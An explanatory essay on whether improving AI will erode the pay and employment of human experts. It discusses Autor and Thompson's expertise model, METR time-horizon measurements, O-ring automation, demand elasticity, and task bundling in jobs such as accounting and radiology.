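# Whether human expertise will lose economic value as AI improves, and how long the effects on jobs take to appear

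## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Surgeons, patent lawyers and software engineers earn more than most workers because few people can do what they do. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of their work. Economists disagree about whether better AI will make such skills less valuable, and about how long any change will take to appear in pay and employment. Both disagreements depend on why scarce skills pay well, which David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains with two everyday occupations.

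Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, and in both jobs a lapse of attention can kill people. Yet the median crossing guard in the United States earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380, according to *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026). These figures date from 2024 or earlier, since *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) also used them. The gap was similar in 2022, when the medians were $33,380 and $132,250, according to *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024), an essay in the magazine Noema.

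Autor attributes the difference to training. In most states a crossing guard needs no formal training or certificate, while an air traffic controller needs years of education and apprenticeship. Most controllers could therefore fill in if a town ran short of crossing guards, but crossing guards could not fill in for controllers.

For Autor and Thompson, knowledge has economic value only if people need it to reach a goal that others will pay for, and few people have it. Expertise in this sense is knowledge or skill that meets both conditions. The work's importance to society is not one of them. Childcare workers look after other people's children but earn some of the lowest wages in the country, because the job requires little training.

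Expertise can lose its value when either condition fails. Autor lists farriery (shoeing horses) and spell-checking among the skills that once earned a premium. Shoeing a horse is as hard as it ever was, but far fewer people need a working horse, so most of the market has gone. People still want correct spelling, but spell-checking is no longer a scarce skill because word processors do it for almost nothing. The worry about AI is mostly about scarcity. Patients will still want a correct diagnosis, but more people, or machines, may be able to provide one.

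### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person earns a salary for doing. The slides *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, describe a radiologist who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff, writes up findings and keeps up with research. Employers often can't separate the tasks in a job. In the 2025 journal article behind the slides, Autor and Thompson point out that most professionals file their own travel expense claims, although the task uses none of their professional skill, because only the traveller knows why the expense arose. So a machine that reads scans better than any radiologist has taken over one task, and what happens to the radiologist depends a good deal on the other tasks.

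Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for. In a well-known 2024 estimate, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were relevant to about 14% of the tasks in the average occupation, and to 30 to 34% with supporting technology partly in place. Autor and Thompson reproduce these figures, which describe much weaker models than today's. Exposure does not measure whether workers gain or lose, and Autor and Thompson complain, with some justification, that economists habitually treat it as if it meant job loss.

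Software that proofreads adds to the exposure of both professors and editorial assistants, since both proofread, but it can affect them differently. The professor gains time for research, while the assistant loses a large part of the work the publisher was paying for. Autor and Thompson have built a model of wages on this difference, in which the effect depends on which tasks are automated as well as how many. AI is a complement to a worker when it raises demand for that worker's labour, and a substitute when it lowers that demand. The same program could therefore be a complement to the professor and a substitute for the assistant.

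A complement can also turn into a substitute as the technology improves. For a short period in chess and Go, a human and a machine playing as a team could beat either one alone. Then the machines got better, until the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson suspect the same may be happening in customer service.

Displacement is the loss of a job because a technology now does the work, whether or not the worker finds another job. It does not include a fall in pay for workers who keep their jobs after a new technology arrives, or a fall in employment because a firm stops replacing people who retire.

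Pay and employment need not move in the same direction. Between 1980 and 2018, on the US figures in Autor and Thompson, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249%, against 49% for other occupations, while their hourly pay grew somewhat more slowly than other workers' (16% against 20%). The number of proofreaders fell by 60%, but the pay of those who remained rose by 44%. Whether technology was "bad for" proofreaders therefore depends on whether the question is about pay or employment, and the same applies to AI and lawyers.

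### What AI can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI's abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR has a large collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

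A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than the humans. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

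METR introduced the measure in March, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best public models then had a horizon of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results and added much longer tasks. According to a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

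The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive, since they came in the harder range.

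What the time horizon can't do is tell anyone how much of a job AI could take over. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs:

- The human times come from people new to the task, closer to a fresh hire or a freelance contractor than to an employee who knows the project.
- The tasks come mostly from software and neighbouring fields, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly from one field to another.
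- Most jobs involve other people, and no algorithm can score whether the work went well.

Tests on messier work support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI describes giving tasks from the group's actual work to six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR's November update included a similar exercise, in which models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that the staff found none of the designs good enough, though the best model came close, and that a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short.

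The writer and investor Ramez Naam makes the sharpest version of the complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap probably comes from the kind of task, since METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and real assignments seldom are. Naam's comparison is therefore a good reason not to read METR's result as showing that AI can do a week of anybody's job, though it gives little reason to doubt that AI is improving quickly at work with a checkable answer.

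### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI lowers the price of expertise is a separate question from how long any effect takes to appear in the labour market. People often confuse the two, and the evidence then seems to support whatever they already thought.

If AI became able tomorrow to do everything a tax adviser does, advisers' pay would not fall immediately. Firms would first have to adopt the technology, which means using it, not just being able to buy it. Clients would have to accept the results, and employers would have to change whom they hired and what they offered. The lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and a measurable change in pay or employment. If advisers' pay were unchanged a year into the lag, an economist could not tell from the pay data alone whether the expertise had kept its value or the fall had not arrived yet.

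Conversely, a quick drop in hiring after a new model comes out would show that firms can react fast, but not that expertise had become worthless, because firms might be cutting only the tasks that AI does well and paying more for the rest.

Four positions recur in the debate. Some are about the price of expertise and others are about when the effects on jobs will appear, so a person can hold more than one.

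The bleakest possibility is that expertise becomes cheap. Autor and Thompson describe this as one possible future, in which machines do any task better, faster and at lower cost than people, and most people have nothing left to sell. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think one very well-paid kind of expertise is close to that point. They expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers by some time in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development down. Their forecast is about capability, and it implies nothing definite about when, say, accountants' salaries would fall.

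Another position is that AI redistributes expertise. Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* argues that AI could let many more workers take on high-stakes decisions that elite experts now keep to themselves. In medicine, the standard example, if AI helps nurse practitioners diagnose complex conditions, their pay may rise and doctors' pay may fall, and patients in places that can't attract a specialist get better care. Whether expertise loses value in this case depends on whose expertise we mean.

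Others expect the human work that remains to become more valuable. When software takes over the routine part of a job, the worker spends more time on the difficult part, which fewer people can do. New kinds of work may also appear. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by Autor and three co-authors, reports that such work has tended to pay more because it requires expertise that is still scarce.

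The last position is that the effects will be large but will come late. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are much less sure about 2040 and 2050. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the change far sooner. He warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

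## How automating part of a job raises or lowers the pay for its expertise

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States did similar work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock, compiled inventories and computed prices. Much of this work followed explicit rules, so computers took over a large part of both jobs over the next four decades.

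By 2018 the number of accounting clerks had fallen by 32%, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks had risen by 175%, while their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for workers. Software took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that need training to solve. In the stockroom, software and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part. The remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

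### The model

The model places workers and tasks on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, fall below zero. Everyone can do them and, by assumption, machines never take them over.

Each occupation also has a position on the scale, φ (phi), which is the level of its hardest task. The job bundles that task with all the easier expert tasks and some generic ones. To produce anything, workers must do every task in the bundle that a machine doesn't do. Most of the model's unusual results come from this assumption.

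A single number, I, describes the state of automation. Machines do every expert task up to I, and people do the rest. An occupation needs an expert until I reaches its φ, after which only generic work is left and anyone can take the job.

The share of an occupation's tasks that machines do is

α = min(φ, I) / T, with T = φ + θ(1 − φ)

The top of the fraction is the amount of automated work, and T is the total amount of work in the occupation. The constant θ (theta) sets how much generic work there is. Pay in the occupation, w, is then

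w = [(1 − α) × (Y / L) × (η / r)^(α(λ − 1))]^(1 / (λ − α(λ − 1)))

Here Y is the economy's total output and L is the number of workers in the occupation. The productivity of machines relative to labour is η (eta), and r is the cost of renting a machine, so η / r measures how cheap machine work is. The symbol λ (lambda) acts as the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Autor and Thompson assume it is greater than one, so customers spend more in total on an occupation's output when it gets cheaper.

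Automating part of a job lowers pay by raising α, which shrinks the workers' share of the occupation's earnings, (1 − α). It also raises pay by making each worker more productive, because cheap machines now do part of the job. Under the model's assumptions, machines are productive enough that the productivity gain outweighs the loss of share.

That is good for everyone as long as L stays the same, which it does while the job still needs an expert. When the last expert task is automated, people who previously could not do the job enter it, so L jumps and pay drops to the level of every other job that needs no expertise.

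Autor and Thompson illustrate the model with λ = 4, θ = 1.5 and η = 15, and one unit each of labour and machines. Solving their equations with these values gives the figures below for an occupation in the middle of the scale and another near the top. The units of pay are arbitrary, so only the changes matter.

| Automation has reached | Pay at φ = 0.4 | Workers at φ = 0.4 | Pay at φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
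| 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Just under 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

At first, machines take over tasks that were easy for workers in the middle occupation, and those workers' pay rises by about a fifth. When machines take over their hardest task too, their pay falls by almost 30% and the workforce in their occupation nearly triples. The more expert occupation only gains. Pay in the middle occupation later recovers a little, as the economy grows and some workers leave for other jobs that automation has just opened up.

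In this model, then, rising pay is no sign that an occupation is safe, because pay rises right up to the drop.

The equations support the argument about removing hard tasks better than the one about removing easy tasks. Autor and Thompson write that removing easy tasks reduces the number of qualified workers. In the equations that number doesn't change, because workers qualify by being able to do the hardest task, which is still part of the job. The occupation shrinks only relative to those that have just become open to more workers. A real accounting clerk who now spends all day on difficult cases may well need to be better at them than before, but the model doesn't include this effect.

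It also holds the supply of expertise fixed, so nobody trains to become an expert when expert pay rises. That is a strong assumption for a theory tested over four decades.

### Which tasks go matters as well as how many

Most economists who study automation use the task model, which Autor, Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others developed. In that model, employers can assign each task separately to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. When employers automate tasks that a group of workers does, that group's share of output falls, which pushes its pay down. Higher productivity may offset some or all of the loss.

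Automating part of a job could raise or lower its pay, but the direction doesn't depend on whether the lost tasks were the hard or the easy part. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks, so under the task model their pay should have moved in the same direction.

Autor and Thompson extend the task model. In their account, the number of tasks in a job affects demand for workers. If a job loses tasks, employers need less of that labour, and both pay and employment fall. The difficulty of the remaining tasks affects supply, because it determines who can do the job. A change in supply moves pay and employment in opposite directions, as happened with both kinds of clerk.

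### Forty years of job descriptions

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task requires from the vocabulary used to describe it. People tend to use a specialised word only when plain words would take too long. A task description full of such words therefore probably describes work that few people know how to do.

Autor and Thompson used an index that combines how often a word appears in school and college reading with how widely it is spread across subjects. Spread matters because a rare word like "pernicious" can turn up in writing on any subject, whereas "elasticity" nearly always signals economics. "Color" scores 61.0 on this index and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" almost 1,000 times less common. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that a higher score means more expertise, then averaged the scores of the words in each task and the tasks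 in each occupation.

The measure is crude. It misclassifies everyday words such as "mop" as specialist terms, so Autor and Thompson used a list of words that ten-year-olds know to correct the worst errors. It also works poorly for managers, because their official task descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, though they earn less than half as much.

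Even so, the scores predict pay. An occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid roughly 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. The paper's tables show that these figures are without controls, although Autor and Thompson's plain-language essay describes them as controlling for education and type of occupation. Controlling for education alone reduces the premium to about 14% in 1980 and 17% in 2018.

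Next, Autor and Thompson compared the US Labor Department's job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. The department had rewritten nearly all of them, so they could not match tasks by exact wording. They used an OpenAI model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If a 1977 task had a close enough counterpart in 2018, they counted it as retained. They chose the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. For file clerks, operating a keypunch had dropped out of the job by 2018, and entering data into computer systems had been added.

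Autor and Thompson calculated the effect of losing tasks by subtracting the average expertise of all the 1977 tasks from the average expertise of those that survived. If the surviving tasks require more expertise than the old average, the job has become more expert. They treated added tasks in the same way and compared the combined effect with changes in pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

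| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

All four effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are modest. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after adjusting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation.

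These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, the kind that computers were good at. About half of all tasks in the 1977 descriptions were routine, compared with a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would have changed if every routine task had disappeared. This prediction uses only the 1977 descriptions, so later events could not have influenced it.

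Pay fell relative to other occupations in jobs that would have become easier without their routine tasks, and rose in jobs that would have become harder. The rise and the fall were similar in size for the same change in predicted expertise. This is the best evidence for the theory. It also helps explain the old puzzle of why pay in routine jobs often held up while the number of those jobs shrank.

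The same test is less convincing for employment. It shows no clear effect in the full sample, and a strong effect only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They leave these out because their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. But people worry that AI will make that assumption false, so the four occupations deserve more attention than they get.

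Two other uncertainties affect how the clerks' story applies to experts today. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers needed only so much bookkeeping, not because fewer people qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, though their assumption about demand rules it out. They also can't say with confidence how much of a fall in an occupation's average pay came from pay cuts for existing workers and how much from less skilled, lower-paid workers joining. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right.

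An occupation can also go through both kinds of change in turn. Autor and Thompson point to Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over most of the thinking and left people with the lifting and carrying. Amazon now wants robots to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs. The jobs that remain could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

### Letting more people do expert work

When AI takes over an expert task, the expertise of people who could already do it loses some of its value, but other people gain access to the work. Autor's 2024 essay in Noema is mostly about the people who gain access. He argues that computers made professionals' judgement more valuable by giving them cheap information, while automating much of the office and factory work that had supported the middle class. He suggests AI could reverse this by helping less elite workers make expert decisions.

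His main example, the nurse practitioner, has little to do with AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree, and they can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900.

Better electronic records helped, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. Nurses and doctors who wanted the new role had to set up training programmes, create a certificate and change the law, against opposition from the American Medical Association. The expertise model leaves out institutions and assumes that anyone able to do a job is allowed to do it. But a licensing rule can protect doctors' pay long after a nurse with AI could make the same diagnosis.

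Autor thinks AI will be most useful to people who already have basic training, and he doesn't claim that it will let complete beginners do expert work. He compares it to a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box. If he followed the video in his old house and found that his box looked different, he would risk a shock or a fire. An electrician could use the same video safely.

The early experiments he cites mostly fit this view. In a 2023 study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%, and the weakest writers who used it did about as well as the median writer without it. But Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI assistance did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, even though the AI was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. The radiologists tended to overrule its confident predictions and follow its uncertain ones.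 All these studies used much weaker AI than today's.

This plan could make existing experts poorer. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps have made that knowledge unnecessary. Autor uses this example himself and doesn't deny that the same could happen to professionals. He thinks it would have benefits, since health care, education and legal advice are expensive partly because so few people are allowed to provide them.

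Both sides accept that incumbents could lose, but they disagree about whether the gains to new entrants and customers would justify those losses. The answer depends partly on how much one cares about doctors' incomes.

A harder problem for Autor's argument is that AI may raise nurses' pay only for a short time. He expected AI mainly to advise and coach the people making decisions, but if it keeps improving, nurses could become unnecessary to those decisions, as human partners did in chess. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the working-paper version of his essay, presents the idea as possible if people use AI well, not as a forecast.

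### Why two people in the same job can fare differently

In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an occupation is equally productive and earns the same. Real colleagues are good at different things. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, drop the single scale of expertise and give each worker a separate skill level for each task. A worker's pay in an occupation is then

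log pay = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + ε

The first term, μ (mu), is the same for everyone in the occupation and includes the price of what the occupation produces. Each s is the worker's skill at one task, and each A is the share of the job's working time spent on that task. The last term, ε (epsilon), is luck.

When a machine takes over a task, the task's share of the worker's time drops to zero and the other shares grow in proportion. In Freund and Mann's example, a job has four tasks with time shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If a machine takes over the first, the other shares become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375.

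Suppose Ann has a skill of 1 at the automated task and 0.5 at everything else, while Ben has 0.5 at the automated task and 1 at everything else. Automation lowers the contribution of skill to Ann's log pay from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises it for Ben from 0.9 to 1.0. If μ stays the same, Ann's pay falls by about 10% and Ben's rises by about 10%, although they had the same job and the same exposure to AI.

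People often choose an occupation because they are good at its main task, so many workers in the most exposed jobs may be like Ann. To find out, Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running US survey that records people's occupations and pay over their careers. They reasoned that someone who earns a lot as a software engineer is probably good at coding, and that someone who could have become one but didn't is probably less good at it. They then simulated automating a share of each type of task, using the exposure estimates by Eloundou and co-authors.

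In their results, moderate exposure raises pay on average because workers can concentrate on what they do best, while high exposure lowers it because machines take over that work. The largest gains and losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many workers who lose pay can't avoid the loss by changing jobs, because the other jobs that suit them have changed in the same way. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, and low earners gain somewhat more than high earners.

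These are projections from a model, not observed effects of AI on pay. The time shares come from work diaries that a language model wrote, although Freund and Mann checked them against other data. The results have also changed between versions. In the August 2025 draft, average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, and the workers who left those occupations lost the most. That draft held the price of each occupation's output fixed, while the 2026 version lets prices adjust.

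The conclusion that has survived both versions is that an occupation's average can hide large gains and losses among the people in it.

### What the model cannot predict

Lawyers and accountants can't use any of this to predict which of their tasks AI will take over next. Autor and Thompson assume in their equations that automation moves from easy tasks to hard ones. They chose that order to represent machines taking over increasingly specialised skills, but the general structure allows any other order.

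Automation can also lower the pay for expertise by taking over the skilled part of a job. In the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced skilled weavers and left people with simple, exhausting factory work. It is hard to predict whether AI will have this effect on a job, because AI learns from examples. Earlier software needed a programmer to write down the rules, so it was much less of a threat than AI is to work that experts can do but not fully explain.

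A correct forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict pay, because the same task can be easy for one worker and require expertise from another, as with proofreading. Autor and Thompson apply this to software engineering. Senior engineers find routine coding a chore, and handing it to AI gives them more time for design. But routine coding is the main skill junior engineers have to sell. The theory therefore predicts higher pay for senior engineers, and lower pay but possibly more jobs for junior engineers, as people with less technical skill enter the field. If junior pay and hiring both fell, lower expertise requirements could not fully explain it, and a drop in demand would be the more likely cause.

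The model is also of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do everything. Autor and Thompson's proof that automation raises the pay of the remaining experts holds only up to a limit, which is about two-thirds of the way up the scale in their numerical example. The model also assumes that workers can always fall back on generic tasks that machines cannot do. If machines could do those tasks too, the equations would not guarantee anyone a wage.

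## Which parts of expert work stay scarce when AI does the rest

In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 he was more hopeful, telling a press briefing in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He added that the 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them roughly ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

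Experts benefit from this only if the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and customers want far more of what experts produce.

### Why the last human step can gain value

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. In this model, a product takes several steps, and its value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the whole product.

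Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done at a quality of 0.9 out of 1, and the product's overall quality is those ten scores multiplied together, or about 0.35. Perfecting one step would add about 0.04. If machines then raise the other nine steps to 0.99, perfecting the tenth adds about 0.09, so an employer gains more than twice as much from having someone good do it. Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces.

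Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks machines don't do, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. They call this the focus mechanism.

For example, suppose a consultant has six hours to write a report with three parts. The quality of each part equals the hours she spends on it, and the report's score is the three qualities multiplied together. If she spends two hours on each part, the report scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one part and does it half as well, with a quality of 1, she can spend three hours on each of the others. The report then scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, so it improves even though one part is worse.

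A second machine of the same quality would lower the score to 1 × 1 × 6 = 6, because it would replace work she now does to a standard of 3. Her firm should therefore automate only one part, even if AI could do all three. This is why Gans and Goldfarb think exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. They also show that workers' income can rise when machines take over only part of the job.

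This result is theoretical, and it assumes that the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. That seems right for surgery, but less so for a help desk, where one bad answer does little harm to the next. Gans also warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay becomes harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the last step too, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker, even though her contribution may be worth more than ever.

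### How many people the last 10% would employ

Gans points out that lawyers who lose 90% of their work to AI might end up with less to do. Whether that happens depends on how much demand for their services grows. If AI does 90% of the work on each case, lawyers would need ten times as many cases to stay as busy as before.

Assume that labour is the only cost of a service and that pay stays the same. AI does 90% of the work for free, and sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers, so the price falls to a tenth. If the demand elasticity, e, stays constant all the way down, buyers purchase 10^e times as much. Each unit now takes a tenth of the labour, so

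new headcount / old headcount = 10^e / 10 = 10^(e − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, headcount falls by about two-thirds, to roughly 0.32 times its old level. At 1 it doesn't change, and at 1.5 it rises to 3.2 times its old level.

Amodei's claim about "everyone" therefore holds only if the elasticity is at least 1, so that customers buy at least ten times as much as before. That is plausible for software, since many small firms would probably commission programs if they were cheap. It is much less plausible for audits of listed companies, since each company needs one a year whatever the price.

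AI also costs money. If its cost is a fraction c of the old price of the service, the new price is 0.1 + c, and the ratio becomes

new headcount / old headcount = 0.1 × (0.1 + c)^(−e)

| Cost of AI, as a share of the old price | Headcount ratio at e = 0.5 | At e = 1 | At e = 1.5 | Elasticity that keeps headcount unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
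| 30% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.51 |

Expensive AI is worse for these workers than free AI, as long as firms still buy it. It takes over the same amount of work but lowers the price less, so customers have less reason to buy more. The price also falls less when sellers keep part of the saving as profit. If they keep half the saving from free AI, the price falls only to 0.55 of its original level. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, headcount then drops to about a quarter of its original level, whereas it would triple if sellers passed on the whole saving.

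The formula fixes pay and lets the number of workers change. When experts take years to train, it may be more accurate for a while to fix the number of workers and let pay change. If the same experts all stay and each produces ten times as much, the price has to fall until buyers take the extra output. If AI is free and there are no other costs, each expert then earns 10^(1 − 1/e) times as much as before. Pay slightly more than doubles at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls to a tenth at 0.5. So even if the O-ring argument is correct about the value of doing the last step well, inelastic demand can still lower the pay of the people who do it.

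The formula ignores quality, and including it would help Amodei's case, because buyers may want more of a service that has become better as well as cheaper. The formula also compares employment only before and after the change, leaving out the years in between. Amodei worried about those years because AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption" on the way. His remark reasonably describes what the remaining workers would do all day, but any estimate of how many would remain rests on a guess about elasticity, for which he gave no figure.

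### When AI can take a task out of a job

All of this assumes that a firm can hand 90% of a job to AI and keep a person for the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Messy Jobs*, argue that firms often can't, because employers pay for whole jobs and splitting off a task has its own costs.

The working paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* builds a two-task model around the cost of separating a job's tasks. In a weak bundle, a firm can separate a task cheaply, so AI takes over that task, the human role shrinks, and workers get a smaller share of the revenue. In a strong bundle, separation is expensive, so AI becomes a tool for a person who still sells the whole service.

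Luis Garicano gives examples of both in *The task is not the job*, an article in the newsletter Silicon Continent. Travel agents used to search for flights and issue tickets, but customers turned out not to need a person for either. Employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. The remaining agents moved to customised, expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may only reflect low-paid agents leaving.

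Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. Much of their work looks like filling in spreadsheets, but they also interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and carry the legal risk. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% through 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%, though a projection is weak evidence for the theory.

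Garicano lists three things that hold a job together:

- Nobody can tell in advance what a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may turn out to be about a much worse problem with the account.
- Doing one task can make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- When several people or machines produce something together, it is hard to tell who contributed what, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for the result.

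His example of the unpredictable customer comes from a large customer service company in Hangzhou, China, which his co-author Yanhui Wu visited. The company had used a specialised AI model for two years but still needed human agents, who could recognise what a customer wasn't saying and avoid the sort of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that switching constantly between AI and people would take too much coordination.

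The case also shows how this protection could fail. Handoffs are needed only because AI can't deal with the delicate calls. If it could, the cost of splitting the job would become a reason to give AI all of it. The same applies to the radiologist if an AI can interview the patient too. A strong bundle may therefore delay the change and then make it more abrupt.

Bundling tasks into one job also doesn't protect everyone who works on them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a top job can survive while the firm eliminates the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In a law firm, the partner would keep the client, but the junior lawyer who reviewed the documents would lose their job. In a talk at Princeton, Garicano himself put jobs made up of clean, verifiable tasks in a separate tier. He expects the price of such a task to collapse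 soon after AI can do it, unless strong demand, regulation or a preference for humans prevents it.

### Checking, signing and unwritten knowledge

If AI writes the first draft, someone still has to judge its quality. Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, says the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026).

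Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours, checking an AI's version takes two, and the expert has to redo the whole task if that version fails. If half the AI's attempts are good enough, the expert spends an average of seven hours per task, two of them checking. If 90% are good enough, the average falls to three hours, with two still spent checking. Better AI turns the expert's job mostly into checking. It also cuts the hours per task by more than half, so whether the firm needs as many experts depends on demand for the work.

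Checking AI's work is worth expert pay only where it is hard. An automated test can show whether code works, but no such test exists for a legal strategy. AI's mistakes have also become harder to spot, so checkers need more expertise than before. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest model's gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. Even experts may judge AI's work badly, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did.

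Signing off on expert work depends on law and custom as well as ability. Every project runs into situations that no contract covers, and someone needs the authority to settle them. Garicano argues that people accept such decisions partly because they can sue, fire or publicly blame whoever made them, which they can't do to an AI agent. Licensing, company registers and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build, and nothing equivalent exists for AI.

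The requirement that an accountable person sign the work looks like the most durable of these barriers, since a better model doesn't remove it. But it guarantees only that somebody will sign. If AI cuts the work behind each audit to a tenth, one accountant could sign ten times as many. Legislators could also let an AI company or an insurer carry the liability. Where accountants still sign, clients would be paying partly for their licence and willingness to take the blame, which are scarce for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

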